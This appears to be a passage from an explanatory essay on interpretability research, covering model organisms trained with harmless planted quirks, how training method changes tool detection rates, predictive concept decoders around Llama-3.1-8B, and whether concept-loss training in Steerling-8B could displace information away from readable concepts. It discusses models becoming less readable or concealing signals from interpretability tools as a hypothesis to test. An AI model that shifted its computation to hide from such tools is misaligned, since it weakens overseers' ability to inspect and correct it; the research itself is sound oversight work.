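Interpretability researchers often test tools on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known quirk, to see whether the tools find it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) asked whether the result depends on how the model was trained to have the quirk.

The researchers used three harmless quirks: believing eight false facts about baking cakes, favouring Italian dishes, and mentioning submarines in military contexts. They made 61 model organisms from two small language models of about 1 billion parameters, using seven methods. Some models were trained to imitate sample conversations, others were trained on documents that contained the quirk, and others learned from pairs of better and worse answers. One method added the quirk during a stage of the model's normal training instead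 of at the end. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, in nearly all cases within 6 percentage points of a reference model.

Four tools then searched for the quirks. One was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. The others steered the model or translated its hidden states into words. In the main tests, the tools could compare each model with its original version, which makes the search easier.

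Models with the same behaviour differed widely in how readable they were. Mixing the quirk into normal training usually made it among the hardest to find with activation oracles and steering. The researchers also made 96 models by distillation, in which a student model learns from text written by a quirky teacher model. The success rate with activation oracles was 41.1 percent for the directly trained models and 16.3 percent for their students. Among the students, it was 5.6 percent when the teacher had learned from pairs of answers and 28.9 percent when the teacher had learned by imitating conversations.

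Diluting the training data with unrelated text had no consistent effect. In eight comparisons using oracles, it made the quirk clearly harder to find in two, clearly easier in two, and made little difference in four. The ranking of training methods also changed with the quirk, the tool and the original model. The random order of the training data seems unlikely to explain all of this variation, because reshuffling the data barely changed the results for the one quirk the researchers tested this way.

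None of these models were trained on a transparency metric, so the study isn't direct evidence for displacement. But readability fell by more than half under distillation, even though the training didn't reward hiding anything. So if Steerling-8B were less readable than a matched model trained without concept losses, those losses might still not have encouraged concealment. It would help to also compare it with a model given the same amount of extra training towards a goal unrelated to interpretability. These comparisons would need more than one tool, because the tools in the study often disagreed.

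Small models with simple quirks may be a poor guide to larger ones, as Szablewski and colleagues acknowledge. Side effects of training seem to matter too. Wang, Bau and colleagues (2026) re-examined two public collections of model organisms in *How to train your model organism* and found that the models often chatted less well and reasoned less naturally after training. Measures of these side effects, including changes in general ability, predicted how well tools recovered the trained behaviour. A fair test of concept losses would therefore need twins that also match in general ability. Guide Labs' smallest pairs may not, because the concept library takes up so much of a small model that the model predicts text less well.

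### Training the explanation but not the model

In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) tracked a training objective and the quality of explanations separately. They left the model they studied, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unchanged and trained an encoder and a decoder around it. The encoder reads Llama's hidden states and picks 16 of 32,768 concepts for each token. The decoder, a copy of Llama with a small trainable addition, receives only those concepts and is trained to predict the text that follows. After further training, the decoder can also answer questions about what Llama is doing.

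The training objective rewarded prediction but did not reward making the concepts clear. To measure clarity, the researchers had a language model describe 400 of the concepts, based on passages that activated them. They then tested how well another model could use each description to predict the concept's activity in new passages. They also measured coverage, meaning whether at least one concept could distinguish, for example, married users from divorced ones.

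With an extra loss to revive concepts that the encoder had stopped using, prediction improved steadily throughout training. Clarity and coverage also improved at first, but began to level off at around 100 million tokens. Without the extra loss, clarity stopped improving and coverage fell between 36 and 72 million tokens, even though prediction was still getting better. By 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts had gone out of use.

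This is a mild case of an empty gain, because concepts became clearer during early progress on the objective but mostly not during later progress. In Steerling-8B's pretraining, label agreement similarly peaked in the first third while the contribution score kept rising.

The choice of objective seems to matter. Sparse autoencoders trained to rebuild Llama's hidden states did worse than the new method with little data, but overtook it with more when they could use 50 concepts at a time. Autoencoders trained to preserve Llama's predictions also levelled off. Huang and colleagues suggest that the prediction objective may be too easy to satisfy, so the encoder soon has little left to learn from it.

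Training could not have displaced Llama's computation, because Llama itself was not trained. But the encoder and decoder could still learn to use concepts in ways that the descriptions don't convey. In one example, the instructions to Llama implied that the user was a man, and two of the relevant concepts had descriptions about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The decoder could treat these concepts as signs of a male user, while a person reading the descriptions might look for someone named Jeff in the conversation.

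Even so, the decoder was useful on tasks it hadn't trained for. When the researchers planted a concept such as oceans in Llama's hidden states, the decoder identified it far more often than Llama did. However, a sparse autoencoder's list was more readable, with more descriptions directly relevant to the planted concept than the list from the decoder's method.

### When each side should be right

Displacement is most likely when a loss penalises a signal that helps the model with its main task and the model can carry the same information elsewhere. It also requires enough training for the model to learn to do this. If a developer fine-tuned Steerling-8B to lower its activation for a harmful topic, for example, the unnamed concepts and the residual could both carry the topic instead. If the critics are right, the named activation would fall much further than the share of harmful answers, and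 a new probe on the main network would still detect the topic.

Even without any hiding, an empty gain should occur whenever a score can improve without better descriptions, as the contribution score can when unnamed concepts take over from the residual. Empty gains should become more common late in training, once the easy improvements that both raise the score and help the reader have run out. Increasing the weight on the loss would then raise the score further without changing people's predictions.

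Training on concepts should make a model more legible when the loss rewards it for showing which concepts are present, the labels are accurate, the concepts help with the main task, and little of the prediction can bypass the named concepts. An X-ray model with a complete list of yes-or-no concepts could meet all four conditions. Steerling-8B meets some of them. Its detection loss rewards it for showing labelled concepts, and a concept such as ranked-choice voting clearly helps to predict words. But its labels contain systematic errors, and no published figure shows how much of its predictions runs through named concepts.

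An outside probe should therefore detect common, well-labelled topics in Steerling-8B's main network at least as easily as in an ordinary twin's. Comparing the two on concepts that Guide Labs left out of its library would be more revealing, because the detection loss does not reward making those concepts readable. If they were harder to detect in Steerling-8B than in the twin, after controlling for ability and extra training, that would be evidence of displacement.
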